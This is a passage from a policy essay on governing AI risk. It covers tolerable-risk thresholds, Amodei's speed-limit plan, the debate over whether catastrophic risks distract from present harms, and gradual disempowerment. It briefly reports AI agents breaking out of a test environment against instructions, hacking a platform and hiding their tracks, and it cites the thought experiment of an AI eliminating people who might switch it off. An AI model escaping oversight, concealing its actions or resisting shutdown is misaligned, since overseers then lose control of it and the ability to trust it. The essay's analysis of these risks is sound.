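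AI fares much worse in this comparison at higher death tolls. The British limit allows 0.01 expected deaths a year from such accidents (50 ÷ 5,000). If regulators allowed the same number of expected deaths from a disaster that kills a million people, its probability would have to be below one in 20 million over five years. The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities a 12% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic mitigations. Some of that 12% is for financial losses and other harms without mass deaths, but the chance of mass deaths would be near the limit only if those harms accounted for nearly all of it. Saeri and colleagues conclude that many systems of risk governance would classify even a 10% chance over five years as "intolerable" and would probably require mandatory measures.

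Aviation regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would suffer each such failure less than once a century. Engineers can justify such a low figure because they test the components thousands of times and know how they fit together. The Carnegie Endowment cites nuclear power as another industry where operators regularly carry out extensive risk assessments. It thinks AI companies, which release products early and improve them as they go, will often produce less rigorous assessments.

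A numerical limit on AI risk would be easy to write but very hard to enforce. A company that had to show a risk below 0.1% could choose experts or a question format that produced a low enough estimate. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes slowing AI development according to risk, but acknowledges that the scheme is less robust if the government is malicious or incompetent, because risk assessment is subjective.

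### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

The most prominent current proposal for separate rules is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026). It outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way of pacing the most advanced models. Amodei opposes a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

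Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is adopting a 14-day wait. To pace development, Amodei prefers limits based on a model's abilities over limits on computing power. The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) explains that under ability-based limits, a government agency could stop a company from training a model whose abilities had outpaced its safeguards, and describes this as close to a licence to train.

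VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote the main objection from David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council. He called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb, but that they don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

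The arithmetic is sound. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of a company's $10 billion revenue, but half of a start-up's $10 million. The same disparity follows from the five-step argument if one rule covers everything. But Amodei's plan is for frontier models, so it would not apply to a firm that adapts a small model to sort invoices. Sacks's objection would be strongest if legislators wrote the thresholds carelessly, or left them unchanged while cheap models became as capable as today's best. As VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about small models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards. A threshold based on ability would eventually cover those models too, bringing the costs that Sacks describes.

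Anthropic is one of the few companies that could easily pay for compliance, so Amodei's support is not impartial. But it is also one of the first companies the agency could stop. A government could partly answer the objection by paying for the tests itself.

Kapoor and Narayanan's three features are a fairer measure of how drastic the plan is than the word "capture". The plan is precautionary, and it burdens companies for what criminals might do with their models, though a company that loses control of its own model is directly responsible. It doesn't bypass normal lawmaking, because Amodei wants Congress to pass it. But it leaves someone else to decide the hardest part, which is how capable a model must be before the agency would say no.

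### Manageable where, and for whom?

A risk that one country can manage may overwhelm another. Suppose an AI-enabled attack shuts down the electricity grid in two countries. In the first, hospitals have generators with fuel for two weeks, and engineers restore power in five days. In the second, the generators run for one day and the repair takes a month. Only the first country can treat the attack as a lesson. A country can also lose its ability to manage a risk, for example if its government cuts the budget for inspectors.

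The same is true of rules for extreme risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a US framework built around mandatory tests by CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The tests would restrain companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with them. If a country put biological weapons on its strict list but gave the testers too few staff, the listing would do little to prevent the risk.

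Calling a risk "manageable" can also mean that someone else bears the harm. For example, an AI system at a benefits agency might wrongly cut off 2,000 disabled people, and four years later a court might order the agency to replace the system and repay the money. The harm would be bounded and the agency would have learned from it, so the risk would meet the definition of manageable. But by then some of the 2,000 could have lost their homes, and a few could have died. People who call such a risk manageable are seldom harmed by it themselves. The Delphi ratings of vulnerability and responsibility also show this split.

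This objection shows that a government needs a stricter test before it leaves a risk to trial and error, though not that wrongful benefit cuts belong on the same list as engineered pandemics. The people harmed should be able to find out what happened, have the error corrected quickly and receive compensation. If they can't, the agency is experimenting on them, and an official who calls the risk "manageable" has mainly decided to postpone dealing with it.

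## The argument that catastrophic risks distract from present harms

Many critics of the AI industry think officials neglect people who lose their benefits to a faulty AI system partly because those officials spend so much time on imagined catastrophes. People who worry about catastrophe complain that work on everyday harms leaves too little money and staff for the largest dangers. Both complaints assume that concern about one kind of harm reduces concern about the other, and researchers can test that assumption.

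### The argument and who makes it

The distraction argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Attention and money for dealing with AI's problems are limited.
2. Talk of catastrophe draws them away from harms that are happening now.
3. Those harms fall mainly on people with little power.
4. The catastrophes are speculative.
5. Therefore the emphasis on catastrophe is wrong.

The argument became prominent in 2023, after leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects some of the reactions. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, pointed out that research funding and attention are limited. The legal scholar Ryan Calo wanted to focus on privacy, bias and environmental damage because they are "actually happening". Joanna Bryson, who works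 on AI ethics, called existential risk a "fantasy". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who said that dwelling on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

The premise about power gives the argument much of its moral force. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises the worry as "deferred justice", meaning that marginalised communities have to wait for fair treatment until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks.

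The argument is still popular. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that the choice between apocalypse and redemption "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines". In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru argued that technology leaders market their products as superintelligent instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. Gebru called this "regulatory capture". David Sacks used the same phrase for nearly the opposite complaint, that Amodei's proposed rules would be too burdensome for small companies.

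Questioning the motives of people who warn about a danger doesn't show that the danger is unreal. People who sell fire alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) makes a similar reply to people on the left who dismiss warnings about AI as advertising for the industry. Gebru's point about liability is stronger, because none of the five elements of Amodei's plan would compensate someone whom a faulty system has already harmed, and a legislator who passed it could easily think that no further legislation was needed.

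The claim that catastrophic risks are speculative has become harder to defend. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) separates "observable" risks, such as lost jobs and biased decisions, from "speculative" ones, such as misaligned superintelligence, whose current impact it lists as "None observed". Its evidence ends in November 2025. Phillips describes how, in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment, went online against explicit instructions, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. This was a long way from a takeover, and how bad such an escape could become is still speculative, but the incident shows that AI systems can escape and try to hide it.

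### The mirror argument

The opposite argument, that present harms distract from catastrophic risks, also starts from limited attention. Victims of present harms can sue, vote and talk to journalists. People who would die in a future disaster can't do the same on that basis, because they don't know who they are. Officials therefore spend their time on visible harms and too little on the largest possible ones. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, tells readers of The Nation to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". The opposite argument doesn't depend on special duties to future people, since a disaster in 2030 would mostly kill people who are alive now.

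Some critics openly ask for attention to move from catastrophic risks to present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply from 2024, describes such critics as wanting to push existential risk "aside, or into the distant future". If the critics succeeded, they would distract from catastrophic risks, just as they accuse others of distracting from present harms.

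Either complaint could be right about a particular budget. The invented country spends $40 million a year on loss of control and $0.5 million on the dosing error, or $1,000 and $500 per expected death respectively. Moving another $0.5 million to the dosing error would raise spending on it to $1,000 per expected death and lower spending on loss of control to about $988. The transfer would help patients a lot and barely reduce the larger programme's budget. In a country that spent almost everything on present harms, a small transfer in the other direction could help work on catastrophic risks just as much.

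### Do warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the second premise on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about existential risks, each with its opening lines. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic.

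Participants in Study 1 rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this "capability" question might mix up likelihood and impact. In Study 2 they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, and in Study 3 they asked all three questions.

The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. A dagger marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

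| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28† | not asked | +0.25† |
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18† | not asked | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
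| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem about a quarter of a point more plausible on the five-point scale. They didn't make immediate harms seem less plausible, and in Study 1 they made those harms seem more plausible. Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

One result supports the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. After the correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect.) In the larger Study 3, ratings were 0.11 points higher instead. The p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely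 for Study 3's participants. The results may also differ for reasons other than chance. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen harm of each kind, while the Americans in Study 3 rated all of them.

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people dismiss bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when time and attention are limited, because participants could give every harm the highest rating, while a minister with time for one bill has to choose. The first two studies did ask people to rank the harms and to support a petition for responsible AI, but the main article reports only the ratings. The experiments also compared headline readers with people who had read nothing, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction takes space from another story, possibly one about biased hiring.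 Newspaper readers also see such stories for years.

Hoes was suitably careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that talk of distant dangers doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* went too far in concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

Campaigners against catastrophic risks may even need to talk about present harms to win people over. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and the results supported this.

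### Budgets, laws and news coverage

Public concern doesn't determine how money and staff are divided between catastrophic risks and present harms. If a donor who cares only about extinction gives $5 million to a new research group, nobody working on present harms loses anything. But if a regulator has ten inspectors checking benefits systems and moves three of them to advanced AI models, benefit claimants lose some of their protection, even if voters care about them as much as before.

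Swoboda and colleagues examined whether talk of existential risk displaces attention to present harms in public life. They reconstruct the distraction argument as a set of claims that such talk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. For each supposed effect, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms.

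They found little support. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs remain. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data could help with discrimination but do nothing about existential risk. (One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so this is not a neutral group of referees.)

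Their evidence on laws is out of date, because California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most advanced models. Phillips reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI research until stricter safety rules exist. American legislators pay more attention to catastrophe than they did in 2024. To find out whether they pay less attention to present harms as a result, someone would have to check whether bills on deepfakes, hiring and benefits became rarer, or failed more often, as bills on advanced models became more common.

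Economic risks got far more coverage than existential ones in the hand-labelled news sample, so coverage of catastrophic risks was not crowding out much else there. Judging by the University College London survey, most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction either.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, however, is one clear case of a shift. It stopped covering several present harms, including bias and privacy, and left them to other bodies. That is fair if governments also read what those bodies publish, but a minister who reads only one report on AI this year may well choose this one and miss those harms.

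### Two research communities

Research on one kind of harm could also displace research on the other. People who study catastrophic risks usually call their field AI safety, and people who study bias, accountability and other present harms usually call theirs AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two groups work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed.

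Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Of the papers, 609 (9.5%) were mixed. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected after five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels.

They also call the links between the fields extremely fragile, but their figures don't really support this. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people with many co-authors. The fields also overlap, since 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record by the same keyword method.

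Two fields can ignore each other while both grow, so their separation doesn't show that one distracts from the other. The collection contained 2,874 pure safety papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers, so safety research had evidently not crowded out ethics research at these conferences. However, two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics and fairness, and the count leaves out journals and most of what companies publish. It also doesn't measure salaries or computing power, where a gap between the fields could matter more.

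The gap is wasteful even if neither field is taking money from the other. Roytburg and Miller suggest checking models for bias with interpretability tools, which safety researchers developed to examine a model's inner workings. They also propose shared tests that require a model both to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. Money spent on such tools helps with both sorts of harm, so the first premise of the distraction argument is weaker for this work.

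### Is "near-term against long-term" a muddle?

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the two camps often misunderstand each other because "near-term" and "long-term" each mix up four things: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are and how extreme they would be. All four are matters of degree, and an issue can be "near-term" in one sense and "long-term" in another. Here is how four issues might look:

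| Issue | AI required | When effects occur | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful benefit cuts | Today's | Now | Well documented | Thousands of people |
| Weaker norms of privacy | Today's | Over decades | Uncertain | Whole societies |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Today's or slightly better | Possibly soon | Disputed | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Takeover by superintelligence | Far more advanced | Disputed, then permanent | Speculative | Everyone |

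Only the first and last rows fit the usual labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect issues like the one in the second row, where systems already in use have slow, lasting effects. These effects might also contribute to a later catastrophe.

Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of the confusion. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible today. The labels have become even less helpful since 2020. Paul Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which would make it a nearer-term problem than the slow loss of privacy.

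Clearer labels would remove only some disagreements. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that wanting to work on extreme harms often conflicts with wanting to work on well-understood ones. Two people may fill in the whole table identically and still choose different priorities. One may choose wrongful benefit cuts because they believe the worst-off should come first, while the other chooses superintelligence. We can use Prunkl and Whittlestone's four categories to identify what the two people disagree about, but not to decide who is right.

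Some of the disagreement is about how the world works. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and 2026. When guests disagreed about existential risk, about 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned causes and effects, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but only LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

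This suggests that better evidence could narrow the dispute over whether catastrophe is likely. The study is less informative about the distraction argument, because it compared optimists with pessimists, and Gebru is not an optimist about the AI industry. People can also agree on every probability and still disagree about whose suffering should come first.

### Separating the risks from the politics

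Sætra and Danaher try to settle the dispute by borrowing from ordinary risk management. They ask both sides to separate the question of how likely and harmful a risk is from the question of what political effects talking about it has. Bryson's "fantasy" answers the first question, while Gebru's charge of regulatory capture answers the second, so it could be correct even if the risk of extinction were high.

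They suggest using a risk matrix to answer the first question. Their example places human extinction from runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at very high likelihood and lower impact, though they stress that these positions are only illustrative. They compare society to a chemical company in which one executive worries about spills and another about the company's long-term survival. A competent board plans for both, but it can also recognise a risk and decide to tolerate it for now, so agreeing that extinction is possible doesn't commit anyone to spending money to prevent it.

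The comparison shows that caring about both kinds of harm is coherent, but it is less helpful for deciding how much priority each should get. A company's board can settle this, but governments, charities and universities don't answer to any single authority. The matrix doesn't establish how many cases of discrimination outweigh a small chance of extinction, and Cox's criticism of matrices applies here because the rarer AI harms tend to be worse.

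Sætra and Danaher also admit that some critics would refuse to fill in a matrix. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. For critics like Bender, even listing extinction alongside other risks concedes too much. They have a point, because someone has to decide which risks go in the matrix. If only AI companies decided, wrongful benefit cuts might never appear. Including benefit claimants would partly fix this, but it would be a political decision made before any assessment began.

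The two sides could still cooperate without agreeing on why, because a law needs only a majority in parliament. Sætra and Danaher mention audits of algorithms and bans on some military uses of AI as measures that both sides might support.

### The choice for governments with few resources

Most people in this dispute live in rich countries. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined what African governments say about AI. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements made from 2023 to 2026 by ten countries and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They distinguish "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, bias and surveillance, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power and AI systems with goals that conflict with human welfare.

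All thirteen national strategies strongly emphasized economic development, but their attention to safety varied much more. Iluobe and Selvan rated it high for Morocco and Nigeria, medium to high for Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda, medium for South Africa, and low for the other six. Governments that discussed safety mostly covered proximate risks and said little about structural ones. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI," and safety got less attention in the country's speeches than in its strategy.

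One explanation is that AI safety is a luxury good, which governments fund only after they have dealt with hospitals, schools and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan think this is partly right but give two replies. First, some of the harms have already occurred, as when altered audio clips helped to inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. Second, large technology companies influence which issues governments take up. The first reply is convincing for disinformation but doesn't show that a poor country should spend money on guarding against misaligned AI.

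Iluobe and Selvan are too quick to call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial", because a ministry with four AI specialists can't have all of them writing election rules and bringing AI into clinics in the same week.

The study is small, and its ratings rest on the two researchers' reading of each document. They left out some material because of language problems, and they note that what governments say may not match what they do. They also thank attendees at an effective altruism conference, where concern about structural risks is common. But the broad pattern is plausible, and it counts against the distraction argument. These governments seldom mention catastrophe, so talk of it can hardly have distracted them, yet six of the thirteen strategies still pay little attention to present harms. The main priority competing with those harms is development. In countries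 like these, persuading people to stop talking about extinction would free up very little attention for the victims of bias.

Some writers think neither side represents poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy countries that talk of existential risk for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It also argues that the usual focus on immediate harms misses what AI could do to the global South.

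The opposite argument, that present harms distract from catastrophic risks, also looks different to a small ministry. A country with no advanced AI developers to inspect can do little at home about the largest risks, even if its government takes them very seriously. Its best chance of influence is in international negotiations, but Iluobe and Selvan note that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Sending a delegation to negotiations costs far less than running a testing laboratory, and several governments could share the cost by sending one delegation through the African Union. Most of their specialists could then work on elections and clinics.

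## How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

Present harms and catastrophes may not be separate problems, although both sides of the dispute over distraction treat them as separate and competing for the same specialists. If fraud, surveillance, false news and lost jobs can together weaken a society until it collapses, an official who works on elections and clinics is also working on catastrophic risk.

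### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event. In the standard example, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's factories and energy and eliminates the people who might switch it off. An accumulative catastrophe comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, which results from many emissions that each matter little.

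In the decisive case, one system does the damage, reaches almost every part of society and gets stronger as it gains resources. In the accumulative case, many systems each damage one area, and the problems then spread and make one another worse, though there may be partial recoveries.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a thought experiment set in 2040:

1. AI assistants spread personalised propaganda and convincing fakes until rational public debate is nearly impossible.
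2. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
3. Democracies adopt the surveillance methods of authoritarian states, and people lose trust in their governments.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.
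5. People who know that AI is watching them stop expressing dissent, and discriminatory profiling becomes common.
6. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, while faulty AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

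The scenario shows how harms could make one another worse, but it doesn't show that small harms are enough to cause a catastrophe, because blackouts across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A better test would be a more ordinary shock, such as a winter storm, that today's institutions could handle but those of 2040 could not.

The step from collapse to *permanent* collapse is the weakest in the argument. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. That explains how damage spreads, but not why nobody could ever repair it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that manageable disturbances could become much more damaging when they coincide, but notes that a permanent outcome "requires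 a further causal argument". Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that humanity survives. That version is easier to believe because it doesn't need the extra argument.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route that needs no shock at all. The economy could be booming throughout. Their argument has six premises:

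1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the institutions need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively.
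5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. People could eventually lose so much influence that they could no longer secure even basic necessities.

The second premise matters most. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems earned most of the country's income and did most of its policing, the government would lose much of its reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which depend largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This could happen without anyone deliberately seizing power, as companies and governments hand work to AI to keep up with their rivals.

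Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In the absolute kind, people can't afford to live because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Only the absolute kind directly threatens survival, but Kulveit and colleagues also regard the relative kind as an enormous loss.

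### Voting, ownership and the chance to change course

One objection is that people could vote to keep control. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet many democracies look after them well, partly because they vote. This suggests that a group can keep its influence after its labour stops being useful. But the officials and police officers who would have to enforce any mistreatment of pensioners are still human, so the example is limited evidence about a society where AI does those jobs. Kulveit and colleagues make the plausible, though unconfirmed, prediction that elections will still be held but will matter less as politicians rely on AI to draft, interpret and advise on laws.

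The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that humans would still own the companies and machines, so they would receive the profits even if AI did all the work and nobody earned wages. If AI systems somehow earned and kept money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. This is a strong reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its wealth, but it gives little reassurance to people who own nothing, and the post accepts that wealth would become very concentrated.

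Taxing AI to support everyone creates a different problem, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as shifting the burden. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A general strike would quickly threaten its budget. If it got 80% from AI companies and paid every citizen a monthly income, a strike would barely affect its budget, and the government could threaten to stop the citizens' payments. Redistribution would solve the economic problem only as long as the state remained accountable.

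The post also argues that the people at the top are unlikely to lose control. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and with honest AI advisers they would see the danger coming and could agree to avoid it. The post's rough guess is that *everyone* being disempowered despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If that is right, the Delphi study already covers most of the danger under power centralisation and misalignment, so adding gradual disempowerment as a 25th risk would mostly count it twice.

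Finally, a slow problem seems to leave time to change course, and the post suggests leaving much of the work until the problem is better understood and more capable AI can help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for modelling only the feedback that makes things worse. People also resist, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and when American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Countries also differ, and the European Union's social protections may cushion job losses better than American ones. A smooth, worldwide loss of human power therefore looks unlikely, although Jedlička warns that the resistance could turn violent.

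A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI could write equally good scripts for almost nothing, studios could ignore a writers' strike. So people may have the most power to change course before the problem is obvious. Work to protect that power has to start before they lose it, which could happen years before they feel any harm. This is a good reason not to postpone all the work, even for someone who thinks the worst outcome improbable.

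### Two tolerable harms that are disastrous together

If harms interact, rating each one separately can badly understate their joint effect. Suppose a country has 100 emergency teams. Each winter there is a 10% chance that a cyberattack will shut down its water pumps, which takes 70 teams to handle. There is also a 10% chance that AI-generated evacuation warnings will send crowds onto icy roads, which takes 60. Either event kills 50 people even with enough teams, and another 100 die for each team the country is short.

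| What happens | Teams needed | Teams missing | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack only | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| False warnings only | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Both at once | 130 | 30 | 3,100 |

Rated separately, each harm has an expected toll of 5 deaths a winter (10% × 50), so the two seem to cost 10 lives between them. But if they are independent, there is a 1% chance of both, and the true figure is four times as high:

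$$0.09 \times 50 + 0.09 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 3{,}100 = 40$$

Expected deaths would be higher still if the two events tended to happen together. Attackers might send the false warnings on purpose, or the pumps and the warning system might run on the same faulty AI model, an example of what *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls a "monoculture effect". If each event still had a 10% chance but the chance of both happening were 5%, expected deaths would rise to 160.

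The separate ratings are wrong because each event becomes deadlier when the other has used up the teams. Correlation alone wouldn't cause this error. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that expected losses can be added up even when harms are correlated, provided that nothing is counted twice and each loss is estimated with the interactions included. If both events together killed only 100 people, the expected total would be 10 whatever the correlation.

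If the two events are independent, preventing the cyberattack would save an average of 35 lives a winter, seven times its rating when considered alone. Preventing the false warnings would also save 35, but preventing both would save 40, not 70. Hiring 30 more teams would save 30 lives even if neither event were prevented.

A slow harm can matter even if it kills nobody directly. Suppose the government cuts the teams from 100 to 65 because new software seems to make the rest unnecessary. The remaining teams can no longer handle even the cyberattack alone, and expected deaths triple from 40 to 120. This is a small example of the accumulative hypothesis. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes a similar danger in farming, where optimising for short-term efficiency can remove the variety of crops and techniques that helps farms survive a bad year.

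Interactions between harms don't always make things worse. A second attack on a power grid that is already down may do little extra damage. The example also assumes that any team can handle any crisis, but *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) says that resilience is always *to* a particular threat. An engineer who can repair a pump may be no use on an icy road. Two harms compete for a response only if they use up the same people, money or public trust.

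Saeri and colleagues asked the Delphi experts to rate 24 risks one at a time. Experts could still include knock-on effects, and the high ratings for competitive dynamics suggest that some did, since competition does most of its damage through other risks. How much the ranking understates joint effects is therefore unclear. Asking about every pair of risks would take 276 questions. It would be much less work to ask what each risk would use up, such as hospital beds or repair crews, and then study only the pairs that would use up the same scarce resource.

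### How to recognise accumulation

Societies absorb most harms. If harms are accumulating, each shock should leave less capacity to deal with the next. Suppose three similar cyberattacks cut off a city's power over six years. If engineers restore it in about five days each time, the city is absorbing the attacks, but if they take five days, then nine, then 16, its capacity to recover is shrinking. Researchers would still have to show that AI contributed, since budget cuts could produce the same pattern.

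The theory of gradual disempowerment needs different evidence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. The most informative case would be a country where work had lost most of its economic value. If its government still responded to voters ten years later, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

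The evidence so far covers only parts of each mechanism. Writing in January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of US GDP had stayed at around 60% for over a century. The most basic economic measure therefore showed no loss of human influence by then, though much of AI's recent progress has come since.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for early signs in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, by searching for exchanges that could distort people's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but a service that handled 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 100,000 of them daily. Such exchanges became more common over time, and users rated them more highly than others, so companies that train their models to please users may make the problem worse, much as the fourth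 premise of the disempowerment argument predicts. But the study measured the *potential* for harm in the text of conversations, not what happened to the users afterwards, and taking bad advice from a chatbot is different from losing political power.

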